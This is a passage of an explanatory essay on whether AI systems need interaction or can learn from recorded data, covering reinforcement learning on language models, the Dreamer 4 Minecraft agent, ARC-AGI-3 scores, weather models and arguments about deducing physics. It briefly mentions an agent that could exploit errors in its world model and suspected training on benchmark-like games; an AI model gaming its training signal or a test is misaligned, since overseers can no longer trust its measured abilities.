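Some replies dispute the measurement. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the pretrained models' successes in later attempts come from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. When they counted an attempt only if another model judged its reasoning correct too, the trained model stayed ahead over many attempts. This objection is harder to apply to the programming results.

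Other researchers changed the training. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on problems that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. They reported that the trained model could solve some tasks that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would have this effect. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. Andre He and colleagues found that GRPO tends to reinforce answers that are already common and does little to reinforce rare correct ones. When they gave extra reward for the rare correct answers, their model could prove a larger share of theorems over many attempts.

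*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that an ordered course of problems can take a model beyond its pretrained abilities. A related method, from Mohammad Hossein Amani and colleagues, gives the model the first part of a worked solution and has it complete the rest, then reveals less as the model improves. With the twenty-move lock, a learner given the first nineteen moves as passive data would need at most two tries to find the last one and reach the reward. It could then practise with the first eighteen, and so on, learning the remaining moves through interaction.

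The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. It completes the task about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, the model succeeds 35 per cent of the time. The pretrained model could already do every step, but it would almost never have completed the whole task. Pass@k with a few hundred attempts can show that training has only sharpened a model on short problems. It is much weaker evidence about long problems, where making each step more reliable could take a model from almost never succeeding to succeeding often.

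#### Passing the results on

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a small model learns to predict a stronger model's written solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero, did solve more problems than its pretrained version at every number of attempts. The small model learned passively, by imitation, but its teacher had learned through reinforcement learning. The teacher was also far larger, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the small model's improvement came from the teacher's reinforcement learning.

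### Learning Minecraft from recordings

In the video game Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond has to chop wood, make progressively better tools, and dig deep underground. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to do this without letting it play the game.

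The agent learned from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had collected from paid contractors. The recordings contain the video, the player's mouse and keyboard actions twenty times a second, and labels for events in the game. Hafner and colleagues used the labels to define twenty tasks and to reward the agent for completing them. When they tested the agent, they prompted it with one task after another, in an order that leads to diamonds. The recordings therefore showed the agent what skilled people did and when it succeeded, which a learner needs when it would almost never reach the goal by chance.

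Dreamer 4 first learned a world model, a network that predicts the next video frames from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to predict the contractors' actions and the rewards. Finally, it practised inside the world model. Starting from a recorded situation, it chose actions, the world model generated the frames that would follow, and reinforcement learning made the actions that led to predicted rewards more likely.

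Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of 1,000 hour-long test episodes (0.7 per cent). It made an iron pickaxe, the last tool it needed, in 29 per cent of episodes. Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11 per cent after being trained to copy the contractors.

Practice in the world model gave the agent no new information about Minecraft, because the world model was trained only on the recordings. The practice still made the agent faster and more reliable, and it helped most with the hardest items. As with the mathematics problems, trying things out helped the learner get more from data it already had.

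Two precautions kept the agent from exploiting errors in the world model. A penalty for straying far from the contractors' behaviour worked much like the pessimism of offline algorithms. Hafner and colleagues also left the extra recordings of successful play that they mixed in out of the world model's training, so that it would not learn to predict success too readily. The world model was accurate enough for a person playing inside it to complete 14 of 16 set tasks, such as building a wall, but its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds and it sometimes changed what the player was carrying.

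The world model didn't need a log of actions for most of the recordings. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of it on all the video but included the actions for only 100 hours. By one standard measure of picture quality, these actions produced 85 per cent of the improvement that the full log produced, and by another they produced all of it. Controls learned in the game's ordinary landscape also largely carried over to two other regions, which the model had seen only in video without actions. A model can therefore learn much from passive video, as long as some of the video comes with a record of the actions.

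#### Agents that did play

Other Minecraft agents have learned by playing. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* compares their data with Dreamer 4's. VPT, the OpenAI project that collected the recordings, also used 270,000 hours of web video. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents Dreamer 3, which began with no human data.

| Agent | Hours of recorded play | Hours of its own play | Result |
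|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, copying only | 2,500, plus 270,000 of web video | None | Sticks in 53% of episodes, almost no tools |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | The same | 194,000 | Diamonds and diamond pickaxes |
| Dreamer 3 | None | 1,400 | Every trained agent found diamonds |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 | None | Diamonds in 0.7% of episodes |

Dreamer 3 had an easier task than the others because it received a list of what it was carrying and could craft an item with a single command. The two versions of VPT make a fairer comparison, since they had the same controls and the same recorded data. The version that only copied the recordings made almost no tools, but after a very large amount of play, the other could make diamond pickaxes. With a better method, Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds without any such play, though rarely. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of online play to correct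 the agent's errors.

A later edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares Dreamer 4's training with that of a language model. Both systems learn to predict a large body of human data and then improve by reinforcement learning on sequences they generate themselves. In a language model, one network is both the policy and the world model.

### Games without instructions

The systems discussed so far interacted with an environment only during training, if at all. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn by interacting after its training is over. It consists of games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The games use no words or numbers and few conventions that a player could know from elsewhere.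 Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included it only if at least two of them completed every level.

The scoring penalises wasted actions. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions for a level and the system needs $a$, the system earns

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

so a system that takes ten times as many actions as a person earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. A system that matched people on the first of five levels in every game and then got stuck would score 6.7 per cent.

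At release, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent when researchers added a harness, software around the model that they had built while studying a few of the public games. The model could therefore read the grid, and its low score had another cause. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. The strategy that people had built into the harness worked in some games, but the model couldn't work out its own.

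By September the results had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the new model's scores with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write for itself. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the Provider Adapter, it still scored 96.7 per cent on its lowest reasoning setting.

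Memory therefore accounts for much of the difference between the two scores. An agent gains little from an experiment if it forgets how it reached its conclusions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, so the fair comparison still shows a large improvement.

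Astra also explored efficiently. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. In a separate test, Astra could write and run code, and in a maze game with guards it wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the patrols. It checked its predictions against what it saw, which is close to the cycle of guess and experiment that the game is meant to require.

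In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) questions the benchmark. He reports that simple strategies, such as making one blind move or repeating the same action, are enough for all 25 public games. The foundation deliberately makes the first level of each game easy, which may partly explain this result. Liew accepts the hidden games as a real test, and the scores of 0.50 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for Astra come from those games.

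Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation believes that developers did this with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on one of those puzzles, it used the benchmark's usual colour code, although nobody had told it the code. Even if Astra had practised on similar games, its exploration would be real, because it still has to discover the hidden games' rules. But its score would be weaker evidence of how well it would cope with a quite different kind of problem.

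The result also does not show which part of training taught Astra to explore. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to experiment from records alone, so pretraining could in principle teach it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not report what each contributed.

### Positions on whether interaction is needed

In 2020, AI safety researchers debated whether suitable training environments would become a bottleneck for general intelligence. Those who thought so pointed to chess, Go and StarCraft. People had expected each game to require general intelligence, but each time training produced a system that could only play the game. Perhaps few environments push a learner towards general ability, and researchers would have to work out which ones do. Human evolution can't settle the matter, because only creatures whose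 environment produced intelligence can ask the question. Critics replied that no attempt at Go had failed for lack of a good simulator, and that GPT-3 had learned many human concepts from existing text.

The critics were right about the early stage, when text proved varied enough to produce broad abilities without anyone designing it for that purpose. But once developers turned to reinforcement learning, they had to build environments, and good ones cost money. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimated that an AI company could reasonably spend a billion dollars on them, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each. The post also argues that better environments already drive part of the usual pace of progress, so people shouldn't expect a sudden jump when environments improve. If so, environments are more of a continuing expense than a bottleneck.

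Gwern's hypothesis that simple networks become intelligent when they learn from diverse experience on a large enough scale has also held up well. It was never a claim that passive data are enough, and the essay's evidence includes systems that learned by playing games. Gwern repeats Yann LeCun's comparison of learning to a cake, in which learning from raw data is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. For R1-Zero, reinforcement learning raised a score from 15.6 to 71 per cent, but it could not have done so without the earlier learning from raw data.

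AI safety researchers often make a stronger claim in online discussions, that powerful AI will require reinforcement learning. They argue, for example, that no dataset can show an AI how to think of a new kind of business and build it into a large company, because the plan would have to be new. The usual reply is that a developer could label examples of good and bad behaviour and train a model to predict the good ones, without reinforcement learning.

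Distillation partly supports this reply, because a student model can acquire abilities that took its teacher a great deal of trial and error, without any trials of its own. But someone has to produce the good examples first, and for a new business they don't exist. One proposed test case was a variant of chess in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares. Its inventor thought that only reinforcement learning could master it efficiently. Someone else pointed out that an old chess program with its rules edited would probably beat any human by searching ahead. Computation can replace experience when the rules are known, but a company's founder doesn't know in advance how customers will react, and has to ask them or try something.

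David Silver and Richard Sutton made the broadest case for interaction in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that developers were running out of useful human data, and that future systems would learn mostly from what happens when they act. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof is a good example of learning beyond human data, but a proof checker is a program that gives instant and exact answers, all of which already follow from the axioms. AlphaProof's success doesn't show how well the same approach would work in a field like medicine, where each answer may take months and cost a great deal.

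*ARC-AGI-3* is more cautious about what current methods can do. It states that reasoning models can automate a field if pretraining covered the necessary knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. The results in mathematics and programming fit this description. The paper also said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were still well out of reach. Five months later, Astra was learning the foundation's games in fewer moves than most people need.

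Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize does not go that far. It accepts that Astra can explore an unfamiliar game and work out how to win. But the games are small and closed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

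## How the actual world differs from the constructed environments

The games in ARC-AGI-3 were designed to be learnable, whereas the hard environments in the formal results were designed to prevent learning, by hiding a key in the labels or putting the only informative reward where almost no dataset would reach it. Natural systems such as the weather were not designed for either purpose. Some real tasks do involve an opponent who hides things, and others need interaction even though nobody is hiding anything.

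### Regularities that nobody encrypted

The computational barriers apply only to data that look random to every feasible test. Natural data seldom do, and Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, look for the reason in physics. There are $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible one-megapixel grey images with 256 shades. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate entry for each image, yet networks with a few million parameters tell them apart well. The rules people care about must therefore be a tiny and unusual fraction of all possible rules.

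Lin and Tegmark's explanation starts from the surprisal, $-\ln p(x)$, which is larger for less probable data $x$. In physics, the surprisal is typically a polynomial of order two to four. For 1,000 successive air-pressure readings from a microphone, a general second-order polynomial has 501,501 coefficients. If each reading directly affects only its neighbours, a few thousand coefficients remain. If the same rule also holds at every moment, only three remain.

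Much natural data also comes from a sequence of simple steps, which a network with many layers can undo one at a time. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer needs about a million units to multiply twenty numbers, while a deep network that multiplies two numbers at a time needs about eighty.

None of this proves that a learner will find the right rule. Lin and colleagues distinguish what a network can express, how large it has to be, and how quickly training finds good settings, and they address only the first two. A pseudorandom function built from a tree of generators computes each label in 128 simple steps, so a network of modest size can express it, but no feasible learner can find the settings from random examples. Lin and colleagues also warn that a simple process can produce complicated data when some of its variables are missing from the record. In this case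 the missing variables are the key and the intermediate strings, which the learner never sees.

Other plausible properties of natural data don't guarantee learnability either. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) proves that methods using only noisy averages over examples take exponentially long, in the worst case, to learn some fairly simple symmetric functions. Researchers often suppose that images lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of possible inputs. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) proves that learning can remain cryptographically hard even when data has this structure.

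*Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) leaves open whether physics implies the layered, local structure that suits deep networks. It suggests that local methods may simply be good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that the real question is how networks find the functions that recognise a dog from pixels.

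The case that nature is unencrypted is therefore mostly empirical. Networks have learned a great deal from images, speech, text and weather records, which would have been impossible if those data looked random to them. Their success is strong evidence about the kinds of data people have tried, but much weaker evidence about other kinds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a proof that certain two-layer networks are cryptographically hard to learn uses inputs unlike natural images or language, so it doesn't show that networks can't learn from those.

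### The same laws in many places

In several of the constructed environments, data about one part are useless for learning about another. A thousand door codes don't help a feasible learner predict the next one, and a record of what happens in state B doesn't show which action leads to reward in state C. In the actual world, physical laws hold everywhere, so a record from one place can fill a gap in the record from another.

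*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024) tested this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model. The researchers trained one version on all weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained others on the same data with the strongest cyclones, Categories 3 to 5, removed either worldwide or in a single ocean basin. They then tested every version on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

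The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker storms. The versions whose training data left out strong cyclones from only one basin had some skill at forecasting them there. All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, so a developer who checked only average accuracy would have missed the difference.

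*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines Dubai's 2024 rainfall, which was unprecedented in the region. Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers, said in a statement carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026) that a model can forecast an event its region has never had if the event occasionally happens elsewhere. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) reports that a model trained only on cyclones from the western North Pacific also works in five other basins, including two in the Southern Hemisphere, where cyclones spin the other way. Its designers built physical constraints into the model, so the training data alone don't explain this result.

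Cyclone forecasting is a hard test of passive learning because nobody can run controlled experiments on full-sized cyclones, and AI systems have done well on it. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which has run live since June 2025 and whose track forecasts have a lead-time advantage of more than a day over the best global models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three AI models with a leading numerical model on 178 cyclones and found that the AI models did better in several respects, though it notes that many people still doubt such models on extremes. There is good evidence that what a model learns from some places carries over to others, provided that something similar has happened somewhere in the record.

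### Partial knowledge that pays

A parity or a twenty-move lock gives no credit for being nearly right. Achille and Soatto think that the tasks on which neural networks succeed are different. In their account, training has to get over a barrier before a new idea starts to reduce errors. The average time this takes grows like

$$e^{\Delta F/T},$$

where $\Delta F$ is the height of the barrier and $T$ measures the noise in training. If $T=1$, a single barrier of height 20 takes about 485 million units of time, while four barriers of height 5 take about 600 in total.

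Their example is a network that learns to tell aeroplanes from cartoon characters. Counting blue pixels helps, because pictures of aeroplanes often include sky. Looking for long lines and sharp angles helps more. The network needs a sophisticated method only for an aeroplane with cartoon characters painted on its side, and by then it has useful parts to build one from.

The account is qualitative, and Achille and Soatto say they have no way to characterise which concepts have such steps. The success of gradient training suggests that many do, but researchers also tend to work on tasks that training can solve. Some real tasks certainly lack them. A password with one wrong character is rejected like any other wrong password, and a reward given only for a correct final answer is the same for a nearly correct proof as for nonsense.

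### What other people supply

The passive learner in the switch-bit task fails because random examples almost never include the two labels it needs to compare. Human records, unlike random examples, contain many useful comparisons because people run experiments to make them, and a paper that reports an experiment usually gives results with and without the treatment. Pretrained models show that a system can learn a lot from such records. But people publish failures less often than successes, and they leave out what they take for granted.

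People also choose examples to make themselves understood, and such examples can help a learner more than interaction can. Suppose a dial has a million settings and an alarm sounds at every setting above a certain limit. A learner given random examples needs about 1.5 million, on average, to find the exact limit. A learner that picks its own tests needs twenty, because each test can halve the remaining range. A teacher who knows the limit needs to give only two examples, the highest silent setting and the next one up.

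A learner can still go wrong with a helpful teacher. In an example much like one of Achille and Soatto's, a learner sees 6, 12 and 18 and must work out the rule. If it tries "all whole numbers" before "multiples of six", no further correct example can rule that guess out. It can correct the mistake if it can assume that the teacher picks at random from the numbers up to 100 that fit the rule, because ten multiples of six in a row would then have a probability of about one in 90 million under "all whole numbers". Kosoy's game rules out this kind of help, but ordinary teaching is much closer to the dial than to her game.

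Simulators also remove the premise that every trial has to take place in the environment itself. Board games and proof checkers are ideal cases because the program contains all the rules. Simulation also fills gaps in passive data. For example, FourCastNet was trained on data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a numerical model of the atmosphere. But a simulator can't supply facts that its builders neither knew nor could derive. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a software company's sales representative who emails potential clients. No simulation could anticipate everything that clients turn out to need.

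### Where somebody still has to act

#### Opponents who hide information

The formal results apply almost unchanged when an opponent uses real cryptography. Someone who records encrypted web traffic for a year is in much the same position as the passive learner in the proofs. Opponents can also defeat a passive learner without encryption. Achille and Soatto consider a system that checks people's identity from images while an attacker feeds it fakes. If the system only receives images, it can add each new kind of fake to its training data, but it stays behind the attacker. If it can change the viewpoint or the lighting, the attacker has to produce a matching image immediately. They argue that the attacker will fail after some finite time, although the system can't know when.

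They also claim that acting brings no such benefit with sound, because the system can only add its own sound to the mixture. This claim depends on their model's simplification of treating echoes as noise, but bats and sonar operators learn about their surroundings from echoes.

In markets, past data becomes less useful as other people learn from it. If public records of past prices showed that a share would rise tomorrow, traders would buy it today and the price would rise at once. Economists dispute how completely traders remove such patterns, but a pattern that is easy to find in the record is unlikely to stay profitable. Kosoy's critics were right that most of nature is not an adversary, but markets contain many adversaries.

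#### Facts and skills that are missing from the record

No collection of photographs taken from the front of a sofa shows what is behind it. Achille and Soatto use such occlusion to explain why control matters so much for sight, because an observer that can move can walk around the sofa. The barrier is statistical, since the photographs don't contain the missing information. The same is true of a loose part in one particular machine, or a customer's plans that nobody has written down. In these cases, an observation is clearly necessary.

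A skill that people can't put into words may still show in what they do. In Cohen and colleagues' toy example, a travel agency employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by intuition and couldn't state the probabilities behind her choices. An imitator keeps a set of plausible models of her. It makes each possible choice with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and consults her with the remaining probability. If one model gives her a two-thirds chance of asking for a vegetarian menu and another gives one third, the imitator asks for it a third of the time, doesn't ask a third of the time, and consults her the remaining third.

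Over twenty simulated runs, the imitator consulted her an average of about 490 times in some 12,000 requests, and no client left. The general theorem doesn't assume that the environment restarts, which matters because a lost client doesn't come back. It does assume that the learner's candidates include the expert's policy, as the half-million in the example did. Learning a physical skill from recordings also depends on what they capture. A video of a baker kneading dough shows the movements but not the pressure, so a learner may have to practise or use better sensors.

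#### Slow answers and changing conditions

The formal results mostly concern the number of questions, but in practice the delay before each answer may matter more. Suppose every attempt on the worn keypad takes a day to produce its clicks, and the learner can have as many identical locks as it wants. With one lock, the adaptive learner tries one code a day and needs up to forty days. With ten locks, it can test every value of one digit each day and finish in four. With 9,000 locks, a learner can submit the whole fixed list at once and finish in one day. The total time is the number of rounds times the delay per round. More computing power cannot make a ten-year survival study finish in one year, although a good early measure of survival might replace the study.

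Changing conditions don't always require fresh data. FourCastNet learned from weather up to 2015 and still worked on weather from 2018 onwards, because the physics stayed the same. A model that learned shop prices in 2015 could not have given correct prices for 2018. The evidence supports the claim that some tasks need fresh facts often and others hardly ever, which is narrower than the general need for continued learning that the big world hypothesis suggests.

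### What three frames of an apple can show

People disagree about how much more a more capable learner could learn from the same data. In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using his observations efficiently. He imagines a superintelligence that watches a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he claims, it would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one.

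He supports this with a story in which stars begin to flicker and send Earth about four million bits, one per second. The bits form a picture, and people much cleverer than we are spend ten years on it before the next one arrives. They work out that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. After a few more pictures, they can predict the rest.

In a 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would make the correct theories of gravity likely, and argues that they could not. The learner sees an apple accelerate downwards, but not that masses attract each other. The same frames could come from a camera in an accelerating spaceship, or from a world where the ground simply pulls on things.

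Two apples in the picture would not help. Each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, so by Newton's law each accelerates towards the other at

$$\frac{Gm}{r^2} = \frac{6.7\times10^{-11}\times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-11}\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

The reply puts this figure about ten times too low, but its argument still holds with the correct value. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on the apples, the gap would close by less than three millionths of a millimetre. If a camera could measure the gap to a tenth of a millimetre, the learner would need to average more than a billion ten-second clips to detect the effect, or over 400 years of video. Averaging also removes only random errors. As the reply points out, one apple may alter the flow of air around the other and draw it closer, and averaging more clips would not remove this effect.

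#### What the frames leave undetermined

Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. For two theories $A$ and $B$ and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

If both theories make the frames equally probable, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change, as with the two lamps. General relativity implies that this nearly happens with the spaceship, because gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region. On a planet, an apple one metre below another falls very slightly faster, but after half a second the gap between them has grown by less than half a thousandth of a millimetre. The frames don't record so small a change, so no amount of computation can recover it from them.

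Yudkowsky accepts this principle. He writes that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a learner can't learn anything about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it. Three ordinary webcam frames contain about 22 million bits, but nearly all of them are redundant or describe the colour of the apple.

His claim holds if "considering" a theory only means giving it some probability, because a learner that uses Solomonoff's mixture of all programs gives some weight to every computable theory before it sees the first frame. The claim would be interesting only if the frames raised the odds of general relativity against simpler rivals. A preference for simple laws could help the learner guess the right ones. In three dimensions, for instance, an inverse-square force is a natural guess because the area of a sphere grows with the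 square of its radius. But this relies on an assumption about what kind of world the learner is in. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's post came from computer graphics projects whose code contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a learner that assumed either would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

#### What is only hard to compute

Other facts are in the frames but take work to extract. Even titotal agrees that a learner could discover three-dimensional solid objects from two pictures between which the apple has turned slightly, because points near the middle move further than points near the edge. Discovering steady acceleration would take a few more frames. Yudkowsky is right that people leave much of this kind of information unused, and more computing power or better methods would recover it.

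His story contains both kinds of obstacle. After ten years of studying the first picture, the best minds on Earth still have two candidate theories, and the first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to favour one. Thousands of years later, people still don't fully know the physics of the other universe. They make their fastest progress after reading physics papers on the aliens' internet, and they finally act by getting someone in that universe to mix chemicals for them.

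The reply goes slightly too far in concluding that an AI could not find the laws of physics without the actual experiments. It would need suitable data, but some of the best data came from observation alone. For example, astronomers measured an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which general relativity accounts for. Henry Cavendish did need an experiment to measure the gravitational force between small masses, but an AI can read his results.

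### How to place a task

The following steps sort a task by what it needs, starting with the data.

1. List what a good performance depends on, and separate the general skill from facts about the particular case.
2. For each item, look for two possible worlds that fit all the available data but call for different actions. If there are such worlds, find the cheapest observation that would tell them apart. Somebody has to make it, but it may be possible by watching.
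3. If the data do settle the answer, ask whether a feasible method can extract it. Look for partial credit, worked examples and an accurate simulator, and check whether an opponent has shaped the data.
4. Ask when the missing facts become available. Facts that stay true can go into the training data, but those that arise only during the task have to come from interaction at that point.
5. Count how many observations depend on earlier results, and multiply by the time each round takes.

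Protein structure prediction is the task of predicting the shape into which a chain of amino acids folds. Experimenters had already determined well over 100,000 structures and put them in a public database, and the same chemistry applies to all of them. For many proteins, the sequence and its physical surroundings largely determine the shape, so the main obstacle was the amount of computation needed to simulate every atom for long enough. AlphaFold avoided that simulation by learning from known structures and related sequences. Gathering the data therefore required interaction, but training and using the system did not. The evidence for this is strong because such systems were tested on structures that nobody had yet published. However, if a protein changes shape when it binds to an unfamiliar molecule, and the database contains nothing similar, someone may have to do another experiment.

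A system can learn general negotiating tactics from transcripts and practise on simulated opponents, but it can't learn from either what a particular seller will accept. Suppose a buyer values a machine at 100, and the seller's lowest price is either 80 or 95, with equal probability. A single final offer of 80 succeeds half the time and gains the buyer 10 on average, while an offer of 95 always succeeds and gains 5. If the seller answers honestly, the buyer can offer 80 and raise it to 95 after a refusal, which gains 12.5 on average. But a shrewd seller whose lowest price is 80 will refuse the first offer and wait for 95, so the buyer gains only 5, less than the average gain from a single final offer of 80. The buyer has to learn about the seller during the negotiation, but the seller can make the answers uninformative, and the buyer can't start again with the same seller.

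**A new laboratory technique.** Suppose a biologist wants to grow a type of cell that nobody has kept alive outside the body. A passive learner could read every paper on similar cells and learn where to start, but somebody would still have to test which conditions work. Suppose there are five conditions, such as temperature and acidity, each with ten possible values, and each culture takes three weeks. If each correct setting visibly improves growth whatever the others are, fifty cultures are enough, and the biologist can run them all at once. If the cells die unless all five settings are right, there are 100,000 combinations to test. If each correct setting improves growth only once the earlier ones are right, the work may take five rounds, or fifteen weeks, however fast the learner thinks. The biologist can then publish the settings and a video for the next learner to start from, though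 that learner may still need to practise the parts that depend on touch.
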